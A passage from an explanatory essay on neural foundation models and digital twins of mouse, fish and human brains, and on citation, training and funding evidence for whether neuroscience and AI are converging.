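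The researchers also tested kinds of images that were absent from all of the network's training, such as still photographs, flashing dots and drifting patches of stripes. With the shared core, a model needed only 16 minutes of ordinary video to reach an accuracy of 0.55 on the stripes, while the other models needed more than an hour. A model that relied only on correlations in natural scenes, such as cats having fur, should have failed this test.

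Researchers can use the model instead of the animal in experiments like Hubel and Wiesel's. Wang and colleagues showed moving patterns to three mice and to their models, and worked out which angle each of about 30,000 neurons responded to most strongly. For the 11 per cent of neurons most selective for angle, the results from the mice and the models typically differed by 4 degrees. However, the model covers only part of the visual system, in mice that had their heads fixed and no task other than watching.

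### From activity to anatomy in MICrONS

The team also applied its core to MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), a data set that pairs the activity of one mouse's neurons with their wiring. Over 14 sessions, researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. They then sliced the tissue, photographed it with an electron microscope and reconstructed about 60,000 of its excitatory neurons and 500 million synapses.

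Slicing the brain ends all experiments on the animal, so only a model can estimate how those neurons would have responded to a new picture. Each session had supplied about 42 minutes of training data. The models' accuracy was 0.58 to 0.76 with the shared core and 0.48 to 0.65 without it.

Each neuron's 512 weights summarise what it responds to. Wang and colleagues tested whether they also predict its cell type. From the weights alone, a simple classifier chose correctly among 11 types 32 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent by chance. The weights improved the predictions even when the classifier was also given each neuron's depth. This control was needed because cell types lie at different depths and recording quality varies with depth, so the classifier could have been detecting only depth. In a companion study, the weights also helped to predict which neurons connect, even after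 accounting for how close their branches were.

The model's training data included no anatomy, so it had learned something about the cells that it was never given. Even so, the classifier was wrong about two-thirds of the time. Also, the information is in the weights that describe individual neurons, so the result does not show that the model's core processes a scene as the cortex does.

### Forecasting a fish's brain

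The mouse model predicts activity mainly from what the animal sees. In *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025), Google researchers and their collaborators instead set the task of predicting a brain's activity from its own recent past, much as meteorologists forecast the weather. They used a young zebrafish, whose brain is transparent. For about two hours, they showed the fish moving patterns, flashes and other scenes while a microscope recorded 71,721 neurons, which glowed when active.

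A competing model receives about 4 seconds or 4 minutes of activity and must predict every neuron's activity over the next half-minute. Its score is the average size of its errors. If it predicts 0.2 and 0.5 for two neurons whose real activity is 0.3 and 0.1, the errors are 0.1 and 0.4, and the score is 0.25.

Most models beat simple rules of thumb, but not always. One rule predicts that each neuron will respond as it did, on average, when the fish saw the same thing before. When models were given only 4 seconds of activity, they beat this rule at the end of the half-minute in 53 of 120 test runs.

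More surprisingly, models that combined information from many neurons were not clearly better than models that forecast each neuron's activity from its own past. Neurons plainly influence one another, so the models had probably failed to learn how. A network that worked directly on the three-dimensional video did best with the short context. Errors tended to cluster in the pallium, a region that probably helps with learning and memory. Nobody knows how accurate the best possible forecast would be, because brain activity is partly random.

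The team has also imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope, and in 2025 specialists were checking the resulting connectome. Once it is finished, modellers can test whether knowing the wiring improves the forecasts. *BrainWideBench*, a newer benchmark, uses recordings from several brain regions to test whether training a model on many animals helps it with a new one.

### Meta's models of the human brain

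Researchers cannot record every neuron in a healthy person's brain, so models of human brain activity mostly rely on fMRI. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues at Meta, 2025) combines three existing AI models, for text, sound and video. These convert a film into lists of numbers, and a transformer learns to predict activity in 1,000 brain areas from them. The training data came from four people who had watched dozens of hours of television and films in a scanner.

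TRIBE came first among 263 teams in Algonauts 2025, a contest to predict brain responses to unfamiliar films. Its accuracy depended on how much a film resembled the training material:

| Test material | Correlation with recorded activity |
|---|---|
| *Friends*, season 7 (training included earlier seasons) | 0.32 |
| *Pulp Fiction* | 0.26 |
| *Planet Earth* | 0.19 |
| A silent Charlie Chaplin film | 0.17 |

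After correction for noise, the average correlation on two films that the participants had watched twice was 0.54. D'Ascoli and colleagues describe this as 54 per cent of the explainable variance, but they did not square the correlation. The correct figure is about 30 per cent.

The second version uses more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people, as d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) explain in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*. Only 25 of those people, with about 450 hours of scans, supplied the main training data. Scans from the other 695 were used to test whether the model works for new people. Its predictions matched a group's average response better than most individual members' scans did. In the data set with the clearest scans, the model's correlation with the group average was near 0.4, about twice the figure for a typical person's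 scan. The comparison favors the model because one person's scan contains a lot of noise that a model's predictions don't.

The team also repeated classic experiments on the model. Pictures of faces, places, bodies and written words raised the predicted activity in the brain areas known to respond to them. Sentences produced a stronger predicted response on the left side of the brain than lists of words did. Neuroscientists already knew about these effects, so the results only check the model's accuracy.

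*An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) points out that these tests left out some of the best-established facts about the senses. One is retinotopy, the map-like layout in which neighbouring parts of the early visual cortex respond to neighbouring parts of a scene. TRIBE is likely to have trouble with retinotopy because it averages its video features over the whole picture, which removes most information about where things are. Someone using it to study the effect of moving a dot from left to right might get a plausible but meaningless answer. The mouse model retains location information, and the positions it assigned to neurons reproduced the retinotopic map.

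### Ganguli's digital-twin loop

Wang and colleagues' models of individual mice are digital twins, which Ganguli proposes using in a loop:

1. Record thousands of neurons in an animal as it behaves.
2. Train a twin to predict the animal's neural activity and behaviour in new situations.
3. Run experiments on the twin, many more than an animal could take part in, and study how it works.
4. Use the twin to design a pattern of stimulation, then apply the pattern to the brain.

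The last step relies on control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a desired state. Suppose a twin of an epileptic brain predicts that a seizure's electrical waves will grow by 10 per cent per cycle, and that each unit of stimulation lowers their height by 2. Without stimulation, waves with a height of 100 would reach 110 in the next cycle. Bringing them down to 90 would take 10 units, since 110 − 2 × 10 = 90. Those 10 units will work in the brain only if the twin predicts the effect of stimulation accurately.

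Ganguli and two colleagues have tried the loop on absence seizures, brief lapses of awareness. They built a twin of the epileptic brain, analysed how it worked and found signals that controlled the size of the twin's seizures. The same signals then controlled seizure size in the actual brain. This is stronger evidence than accurate prediction, because it shows that the twin matched the brain's response to an intervention. But a seizure is a large, regular rhythm, and a model could be used to find signals that control one without capturing much of what the brain does at other times.

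Finer control may be possible. In an earlier mouse experiment that Ganguli cites, stimulating only twenty well-chosen neurons triggered a percept. Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026) report in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* that models with some realistic biology can predict the effects of using light to alter neurons' activity.

### Stanford's digital brain

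On 2 November 2026 Stanford announced the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which plans to build a digital twin of the human brain. The project aims to collect about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That is about 140 hours per person, and the total is more than twelve times that used for the second TRIBE model. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary Stevens and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are paying for the project, but Stanford would not say how much. On 11 November the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants, as Chan (2026) reported in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*.

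More data may help. The second TRIBE model's accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the training data doubled, and had not levelled off.

The team will use two kinds of scanner. A powerful form of fMRI locates activity to about a millimetre but follows it slowly, while a helmet that measures the brain's magnetic fields can time activity to a thousandth of a second but locates it poorly. In the first of ten planned studies, people will watch and listen to scenes, direct their attention, answer questions that test their memory and describe what they experienced.

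Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes that a model that matches both kinds of scan and people's behaviour will reveal activity in finer detail than the scans themselves, and might even rival recordings from inside the brain. But scans combine the activity of many cells, and a cubic millimetre of cortex in the MICrONS mouse contained more than 200,000. If the combined activity of two cells is 10, their separate values could be 5 and 5 or 9 and 1. Timing and behaviour will rule out some combinations, but only recordings from inside a brain can show whether the model's values are correct.

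Daniel Yamins, who led the 2014 study of networks and monkey cortex, is part of the project. He told Chan that he wants to know how to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one: "Where do you perturb so that will happen?" Researchers could use a model to answer that question without understanding how the model works.

### The dispute over prediction and understanding

On 11 November, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bingni Brunton, who helped build the digital sphinx, and Patrick Mineault, who writes a newsletter on NeuroAI. The Transmitter reported that they debated whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation must include the body. Both had written on related questions, and other researchers had already argued each side.

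Sceptics argue that a model can predict a brain well without explaining it. Brunton's sphinx walked realistically with a worm's brain because a trained network at the output produced the walking. A flexible core might likewise match brain recordings without showing how the brain works. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, asked whether foundation models would transform brain science. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, later put the objection more bluntly, saying "You can't explain one black box with another black box" (The Brown Daily Herald, *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience*, 2026).

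The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* compares the new models to epicycles, the circles upon circles that astronomers used for a thousand years to predict how the planets move. With enough circles, an astronomer can match almost any orbit, so a good match does not explain why planets move. The essay also cites a transformer that learned to predict simulated orbits without discovering the laws behind them.

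A short explanation can also be useful outside the field where it began. Psychologists had modelled decisions as evidence building up to a threshold. According to the essay in The Transmitter, this model later explained why some neurons fire faster and faster before a choice. A network that had only memorised which responses follow which inputs could not be extended to a new problem in this way.

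Ganguli, however, argues that a twin helps researchers find explanations, because they can run so many experiments on it and examine all its parts. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* adds an argument from transfer between animals. A chatbot can learn from many authors because they share an alphabet and a grammar. If a network trained on some animals also works for others, their neural activity must have common elements too. This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't identify those elements.

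Mineault (2026) made a more practical case for ambitious projects in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, arguing that neuroscientists who set out to build new tools had often shown that a capability was worth having, even when their own method failed.

The supporters' best recent example is *A hippocampal digital Twin reveals latent structure in freely flying bats*, in which Lowet, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a model, or digital twin, on bats' hippocampal activity and flights. Inside the model, they noticed a similarity between different routes that was not apparent from the bats' physical positions. They then found it in the recorded neurons, which fired in the same order and at corresponding stages of different paths between the same two places. The model had led them to a pattern that people can understand. A further test would be to predict the pattern in bats that were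 not in the study.

The evidence for including the body in these models is less clear. "Breaking the jar", an essay in The Transmitter, argues for including it because the body shapes how a brain works. In the mouse model, removing either the part for eye position or the part for running and pupil size lowered accuracy by less than 3 per cent. But those mice could not affect what they saw, so their bodies had little to contribute. The bats chose their own routes, so their twin is better suited to studying the question.

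### An opaque model of an opaque organ

AI researchers already have the problem Pavlick describes. Neuroscientists who train a large network on brain recordings must then do interpretability research on the network, though it is at least easier to examine than the brain. In *How ‘Neural’ is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) studied the units of a leading model as a physiologist would study neurons. They showed the model simple stimuli and found that its stages represented them in quite different ways.

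Another option is to use networks the way biologists use laboratory animals, by altering them and studying the effects. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, proposes this for language models, while accepting that nobody built them to explain the brain. One method is to train them further so that their internal activity resembles brain recordings. Researchers can also make networks smaller. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* describes two-layer networks that predict the activity of neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice and monkeys.

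AI researchers and neuroscientists now use trained replacement models in almost the same way. Lindsey and colleagues explained parts of a language model by studying a replacement for it, and neuroscientists study a digital twin in place of the brain. They still have to check any explanation of the twin in the brain itself, which is much harder than checking an explanation in a language model.

This shared problem is some evidence that the two fields are converging in their tools and questions, but not yet in their explanations. Neuroscientists could also move closer to engineers by accepting accurate prediction as their goal, but this would give the fields a common standard of success, not a common theory. Neural foundation models would support a science of intelligence only if someone extracted a principle from one of them and found it again in a different kind of system. For example, features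 learned from mouse recordings might also predict the activity of monkey neurons and appear in networks that were never trained on brain data.

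## By 2026: what citations, training and funding show

Citations, training and funding suggest that neuroscience and AI have a growing area of shared work, in which AI mostly supplies tools, but are not merging. This evidence is broader than the fact that some engineers and neuroscientists now build models of the brain together, since a few joint teams could form even if the two fields were drifting apart.

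### Citations between the two fields

In October 2026 The Transmitter published a citation analysis by Renato Duarte, who concluded that the connection between neuroscience and AI is real and gaining momentum, but narrow. Neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI, while much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte wrote that AI's recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little in their actual machinery". He has worked in both fields, first as an assistant professor of AI at Radboud University in the Netherlands and now as head of a computational neuroscience group in Portugal.

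This pattern is expected when two fields exchange ideas but remain separate. An engineer who cites Hebb, or Hubel and Wiesel, credits an idea from the 1940s or 1960s and may know nothing about current research on the cortex.

The concepts may be old because neuroscientists have recently found little that engineers can use, or because such ideas take decades to prove useful. Hubel and Wiesel's scheme took half a century to transform computer vision. A discovery from 2015 has not had that long, so citations cannot yet show which explanation is right.

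The Transmitter also published two replies. In one, Kim Stachenfeld argued that the rising absolute number of AI papers inspired by neuroscience is a substantial footprint, and that many design choices in current AI tools parallel supposed properties of the brain. Some invented figures show how the number of such papers can rise while their share falls:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
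| All AI papers | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| AI papers that cite neuroscience | 500 | 2,000 |
| Share | 5% | 2% |

Four times as many AI papers cite neuroscience in the later year, enough to fill several journals, but the share of AI papers that do so has fallen by more than half. The share is the better guide to whether AI as a whole is moving towards neuroscience, though the number is more useful for judging whether NeuroAI can thrive as a speciality.

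The share of AI papers that cite neuroscience can also mislead. Suppose 8,000 of the later papers are about how networks learn, and 1,600 of these, or 20 per cent, cite neuroscience. The overall share would be low only because so many other papers are about uses of AI in fields such as law and marketing. A fair comparison would follow the same kind of paper over time. Parallels between AI designs and the brain are weaker evidence than the papers, since engineers can arrive at a brain-like design for their own reasons, as they largely did with attention in the transformer.

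Citation graphs may underestimate neuroscience's influence on AI, so the history could instead be traced through the people who carried ideas between the fields. An engineer who uses a convolutional network today has no need to cite the research on cats' visual cortex that helped inspire it. Sociologists use the term "obliteration by incorporation" for cases where an idea becomes so familiar that people stop naming its source.

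Citations don't record the connections researchers make by working in the same place, as some did at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit in London. Geoffrey Hinton set it up in 1998 to study brains and machine learning together, and Peter Dayan, who co-wrote the 1997 paper on dopamine, later directed it. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met there before they co-founded DeepMind. However, people tend to choose examples like this because they were successes. To measure the influence properly, someone would have to count how many leading AI researchers trained in neuroscience and how many in physics, mathematics or computer science.

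### AI research inside neuroscience

Two French studies looked at the spread of AI within neuroscience. Both used 855,691 articles published in 421 neuroscience journals between 1970 and about 2020, each with at least ten references and ten citations. The researchers counted an article as AI-related if its title or abstract contained a term from a list of AI keywords. Only 26,374 articles, or 3 per cent, met this test. The yearly share levelled off around 1995, rose quickly from 2007 and peaked at 10 per cent.

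Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues (2023), in *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience*, examined who wrote these articles and what they cited. AI-related articles cited more computer science, statistics, physics and engineering, while the rest cited more work from biomedical fields. Overall, the two groups' references have become more alike. But since the late 1980s, the disciplines that AI-related articles cite disproportionately have moved further from those that both groups share.

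Of 886,074 scientists, 188,325 had written at least one AI-related paper. That is 21 per cent, although the study's figure is 16 per cent. Such papers made up at least half the work of only 5,400 scientists. The most active had usually trained in mathematics, computing or another technical subject before moving into neuroscience. Those who had trained as neuroscientists tended to write few AI papers.

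To measure how much the two groups worked together, the team counted co-authorships between people who had published on AI and people who had not. They compared the result with shuffled networks in which everyone had the same number of co-authors but random ones:

z = (real links − average links after shuffling) / standard deviation after shuffling

If shuffling gives an average of 1,000 links with a standard deviation of 20, and the real number is 900, z is −5, which means the groups collaborate much less than chance would predict. Fontaine and colleagues report that AI researchers have become more and more isolated since 1970.

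Part of that trend may come from the formula for z. In a network four times as large, the average would be about 4,000 and the standard deviation about 40. If the actual number were 3,600, the shortfall would still be 10 per cent, but z would be −10. The evidence for isolation is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is growing.

For the 2025 study, Fontaine made a map of the same articles. A language model converted each title and abstract into 768 numbers, so that similarly worded articles had similar numbers. Another program reduced these to a position on a flat map, and a third divided the map into nine clusters. Three clusters held 83 per cent of the AI-related articles:

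- **Brain networks and neurological disorders**, such as epilepsy and schizophrenia, had 36 per cent.
- **Biological mechanisms of the central nervous system** had 24 per cent, spread across a very large area.
- **Mathematical foundations of neural networks** had 23 per cent, packed into a small area of its own.

Fontaine then measured how far each article's influence spread, using the distances d on the map between the article and the N articles that cited it:

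spread = √((d₁² + d₂² + …) / N) / distance to the furthest article on the map

An article cited from distances of 1, 2 and 2 has a typical distance of √3, or about 1.7. If the furthest article is 10 away, the cited article's spread is 1.7/10, or 0.17. Since the 1990s, AI-related articles have mostly had a smaller spread than other articles. The gap was wider for articles published between 2014 and 2016, when deep learning was spreading quickly through the sciences. Recent articles had had less time to collect citations, but this was equally true of articles unrelated to AI.

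Such maps reliably show which articles are close together, but not how far apart the distant ones are, so the measure is rough. It still helps explain how AI can be both prominent and confined to one part of a field. According to The Transmitter's *What are the most-cited neuroscience papers from the past 30 years?* (2025), the list reflects the surge in AI research, but an article can collect thousands of citations from one part of a field.

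Both studies also leave out conference papers, where AI researchers publish much of their work. They include *Neurocomputing*, a journal that one of their two databases classifies only as computer science, so some of the isolated "AI researchers in neuroscience" may be engineers who published in a journal whose name sounds like neuroscience. The keywords do not separate programs that detect seizures from theories of how the cortex learns. The data also end before the recent neural foundation models appeared.

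The number of English-language articles combining AI and neuroscience has grown quickly, according to ETO, a data project at Georgetown University. Between 2019 and 2024, the yearly number rose by 254 per cent in India, 144 per cent in China and 57 per cent in the United States. India produced the most articles over the period, 3,993, but they averaged 13 citations each, compared with 26 for the 2,868 from the United States.

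### How unified neuroscience is

Low citation rates between AI and neuroscience would be weaker evidence of a divide if neuroscientists also rarely cited work outside their own specialities. *The evolving landscape of neuroscience* (Senden, 2026) sorted about 500,000 papers into 175 clusters by subject and examined the citations between them. Some clusters mostly cite their own work, while others link different clusters.

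The Transmitter's *What a bird's-eye view of half a million papers reveals about neuroscience* groups the clusters into nine larger communities and picks out two of the major hubs, which dozens of other clusters build on. One is the study of brain activity in people who lie in a scanner with no task to do. The other is the study of the molecules that change synapses in the hippocampus. The first centres on a type of recording and the second on a mechanism in cells, rather than on a theory of what brains compute. The essay describes the field as theoretically adrift.

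Neuroscientists disagree about where their field is heading. *The State of Neuroscience*, a project that combined surveys with an analysis of nearly 350,000 abstracts, found that about half of those surveyed thought the field was becoming more fragmented, while about a quarter thought it was becoming much more interconnected, The Transmitter reported. Those who saw fragmentation blamed the volume of research, specialised education and competition between laboratories.

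The lack of an agreed theory of the brain makes a full merger of AI and neuroscience harder. It also lowers the standard that a merger has to meet, since sleep researchers and spinal-cord researchers belong to one discipline even if they seldom read each other's papers. A useful test would compare the citation rate between AI and, say, vision research with the rate between two ordinary branches of neuroscience. If the rates were similar, AI would already be about as close to vision research as some neuroscientists are to one another.

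### The precedent of cognitive science

Scholars have tried to unite these fields before. In the 1970s the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a US charity, began paying for a new science of the mind that would combine psychology, linguistics, philosophy, anthropology, neuroscience and AI. Its founders were united by the idea that thinking is a form of computation. They started the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1977 and a learned society two years later, and universities later created departments and degrees.

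In 2019 Rafael Núñez and colleagues concluded in *Nature Human Behaviour* that cognitive science had never become a coherent discipline. They examined the backgrounds of authors in the journal *Cognitive Science*, the journals linked to it by citation, where the staff of cognitive science departments had earned their doctorates, and which courses undergraduates had to take. All four measures supported the conclusion. Psychology had largely absorbed the field's research, and universities did not agree on what a student of cognitive science should learn.

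Several cognitive scientists disagreed. Robert French replied that the field was alive and well, and that the critics had focused on details and missed the larger picture. Dedre Gentner argued that cognitive science is pluralistic and ought to be, so a lack of uniformity is not a failure. These replies make sense if the aim was to get people from different disciplines to work on the same problems, but they give less support to the original hope of a single integrated theory.

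A science of intelligence could develop as cognitive science did, with a journal, a society and departments but no shared theory, so new NeuroAI journals and workshops are weak evidence of a merger. The largest partner in cognitive science also came to dominate it. In NeuroAI that partner would probably be AI, which has far more money. Colin Bredenberg's worry about neuroscientists importing unsuitable tools would then apply to a whole discipline. Núñez and colleagues' measures would be a good way to track this, especially whether departments hire people trained in the combined subject and whether universities teach it the same way.

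### Degrees, conferences and joint posts

Students can already train in both fields. Carnegie Mellon University offers a joint doctorate in neural computation and machine learning, and MIT's computer scientists and brain scientists run an undergraduate degree in computation and cognition. Duarte took a joint doctorate in computational neuroscience at the universities of Freiburg and Edinburgh. However, most students in either field do not take a joint programme.

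It is more common to add technical courses to an ordinary neuroscience degree. Many of the scientists who answered a survey by The Transmitter said that training in computational neuroscience, data science and statistics would have to expand, though not at the expense of scientific method and critical thinking. In November 2026, six neuroscientists discussed what to keep from traditional training, what to drop and what to add for The Transmitter's *Rethinking neuroscience graduate education in the age of AI*. Learning to program a neural network gives neuroscience students a tool, but for the fields to converge in their explanations, AI students would also need to learn how to judge an experiment on a brain, and there is much less sign of that.

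NeurIPS, now one of the largest AI conferences, began in 1987 as a meeting for people who studied brains as well as people who built machines, and its full name is still Neural Information Processing Systems. It now attracts well over ten thousand people, most of whom work on AI. Many computational neuroscientists go to a smaller meeting called Cosyne. The 2026 meeting drew 1,366 people, according to ccli, who attended and wrote *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* Chris Olah of Anthropic, one of the founders of interpretability research, gave a keynote there. His invitation is some evidence that the two fields share research questions.

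A newer workshop series runs alongside the AAAI conference, another large AI meeting. The first workshop was in Singapore in January 2026, and the second will be in Montreal in February 2027. Two of its four themes cover what AI can take from neuroscience, and the other two cover the reverse. *NeuroAI Workshop 2027* (2026) calls for common benchmarks that would connect the two directions "rather than leaving them as separate literatures", as they mostly are now.

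One of the speakers, Blake Richards, manages a research team at Google and teaches in both computer science and neurology at McGill University. Stachenfeld works at both Google DeepMind and Columbia University, according to The Transmitter. People with such posts can carry ideas between the fields without citing anything. But joint posts also make sense if the fields remain distinct, because a person then has to belong to two organisations to work in both.

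### Who pays

Companies pay for most of the largest AI systems, while governments pay for much of basic brain research. The main US programme for new ways of studying the brain is the BRAIN Initiative, which President Obama launched in 2013 and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) leads. It has also promoted contact with AI, and in 2024 it held a NeuroAI workshop, which Grace Hwang and Joe Monaco, who helped to organise it, discussed on a podcast from The Transmitter (2024). The National Science Foundation (NSF) held its own workshop in 2025.

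Funding for the BRAIN Initiative fell from $680 million in 2023 to $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025. For 2026, the White House proposed cutting the whole NIH budget by about 40 per cent and the NSF's by more than half, but Congress did not accept cuts on that scale. A spending bill described by The Transmitter included a 33 per cent increase for the BRAIN Initiative, which would bring its funding to about $427 million, still more than a third below the 2023 level.

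The same bill let the NIH continue to pay for several years of a grant at once, which could reduce the number of grants. Suppose the agency has $100 million for new projects that each cost $1 million a year for five years. It can start only 20 projects if it pays in full at the start, but 100 if it pays year by year and finds the money for later years as they come. After returning from the BRAIN Initiative's meeting in August 2026, Mineault called the mood "febrile" and mentioned fluctuating funding, proposals for new organisational structures and the rapid advance of AI.

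The argument for this spending depends partly on how closely the fields are connected. If AI companies expected to need new findings about the brain, they would have a reason to pay for some of the research. Duarte's results suggest that they mostly use old findings, which are free. A company also has little reason to pay for a discovery that may take 50 years to become useful and that its competitors can read about. Public funders will therefore probably have to keep paying for most basic neuroscience. They would be unwise to justify it mainly by its benefits for AI, because treating disease and understanding the brain are reasons to fund it whatever engineers do next.

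Mariya Toneva and others call artificial networks "model organisms". An essay summarised by The Transmitter argues that the term could distort funding priorities and that it disregards what biologists can explain from the shared evolutionary history of living things. For example, a finding about a mouse's synapses probably applies at least partly to people because both inherited those synapses from a common ancestor. Researchers cannot assume this of a language model, so they have to test each similarity separately.

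### Reviewers and rules

It would be risky at present for the same experts to review proposals about both brains and machines, as they could if the two belonged to one science. A specialist in brain scans might have caught the problem with randomly chosen test sentences before a specialist in language models did, but a physiologist might not notice that a large network's training data included its test data. Funders who support joint projects need reviewers from both fields until researchers in each have learned to spot the other's usual mistakes.

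In April 2025 the NIH announced that it would give priority to research methods based on human biology, including computer models, and reduce its use of animals. Digital twins could take over some experiments, but researchers train them on data from animals and still have to check their predictions in new animals. For now such models can reduce the number of animals in some studies but cannot replace them altogether.

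Current research rules depend mainly on what is being studied, not on how it learns. An NIH-funded US laboratory needs a committee's approval to put an electrode into a mouse's brain, but not into a fruit fly's, because the policy covers only vertebrates. Rules on human tissue mostly protect the donor's consent and privacy, so they barely cover a dish of human neurons that plays Pong. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research.

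A successful science of intelligence might make these categories look arbitrary, since it would describe the mouse, the dish and the program with the same equations. But the three would not necessarily need the same protection. The usual reason for protecting laboratory animals is that they can suffer, and sharing a learning rule with an animal does not show that something else can suffer too. An engineer needs no one's permission to withhold reward from a program trained by temporal-difference learning, even though the program calculates much the same error as a mouse's dopamine neurons seem to. To decide whether that should change, regulators would need a theory of which systems can feel, and neither field has agreed on one.
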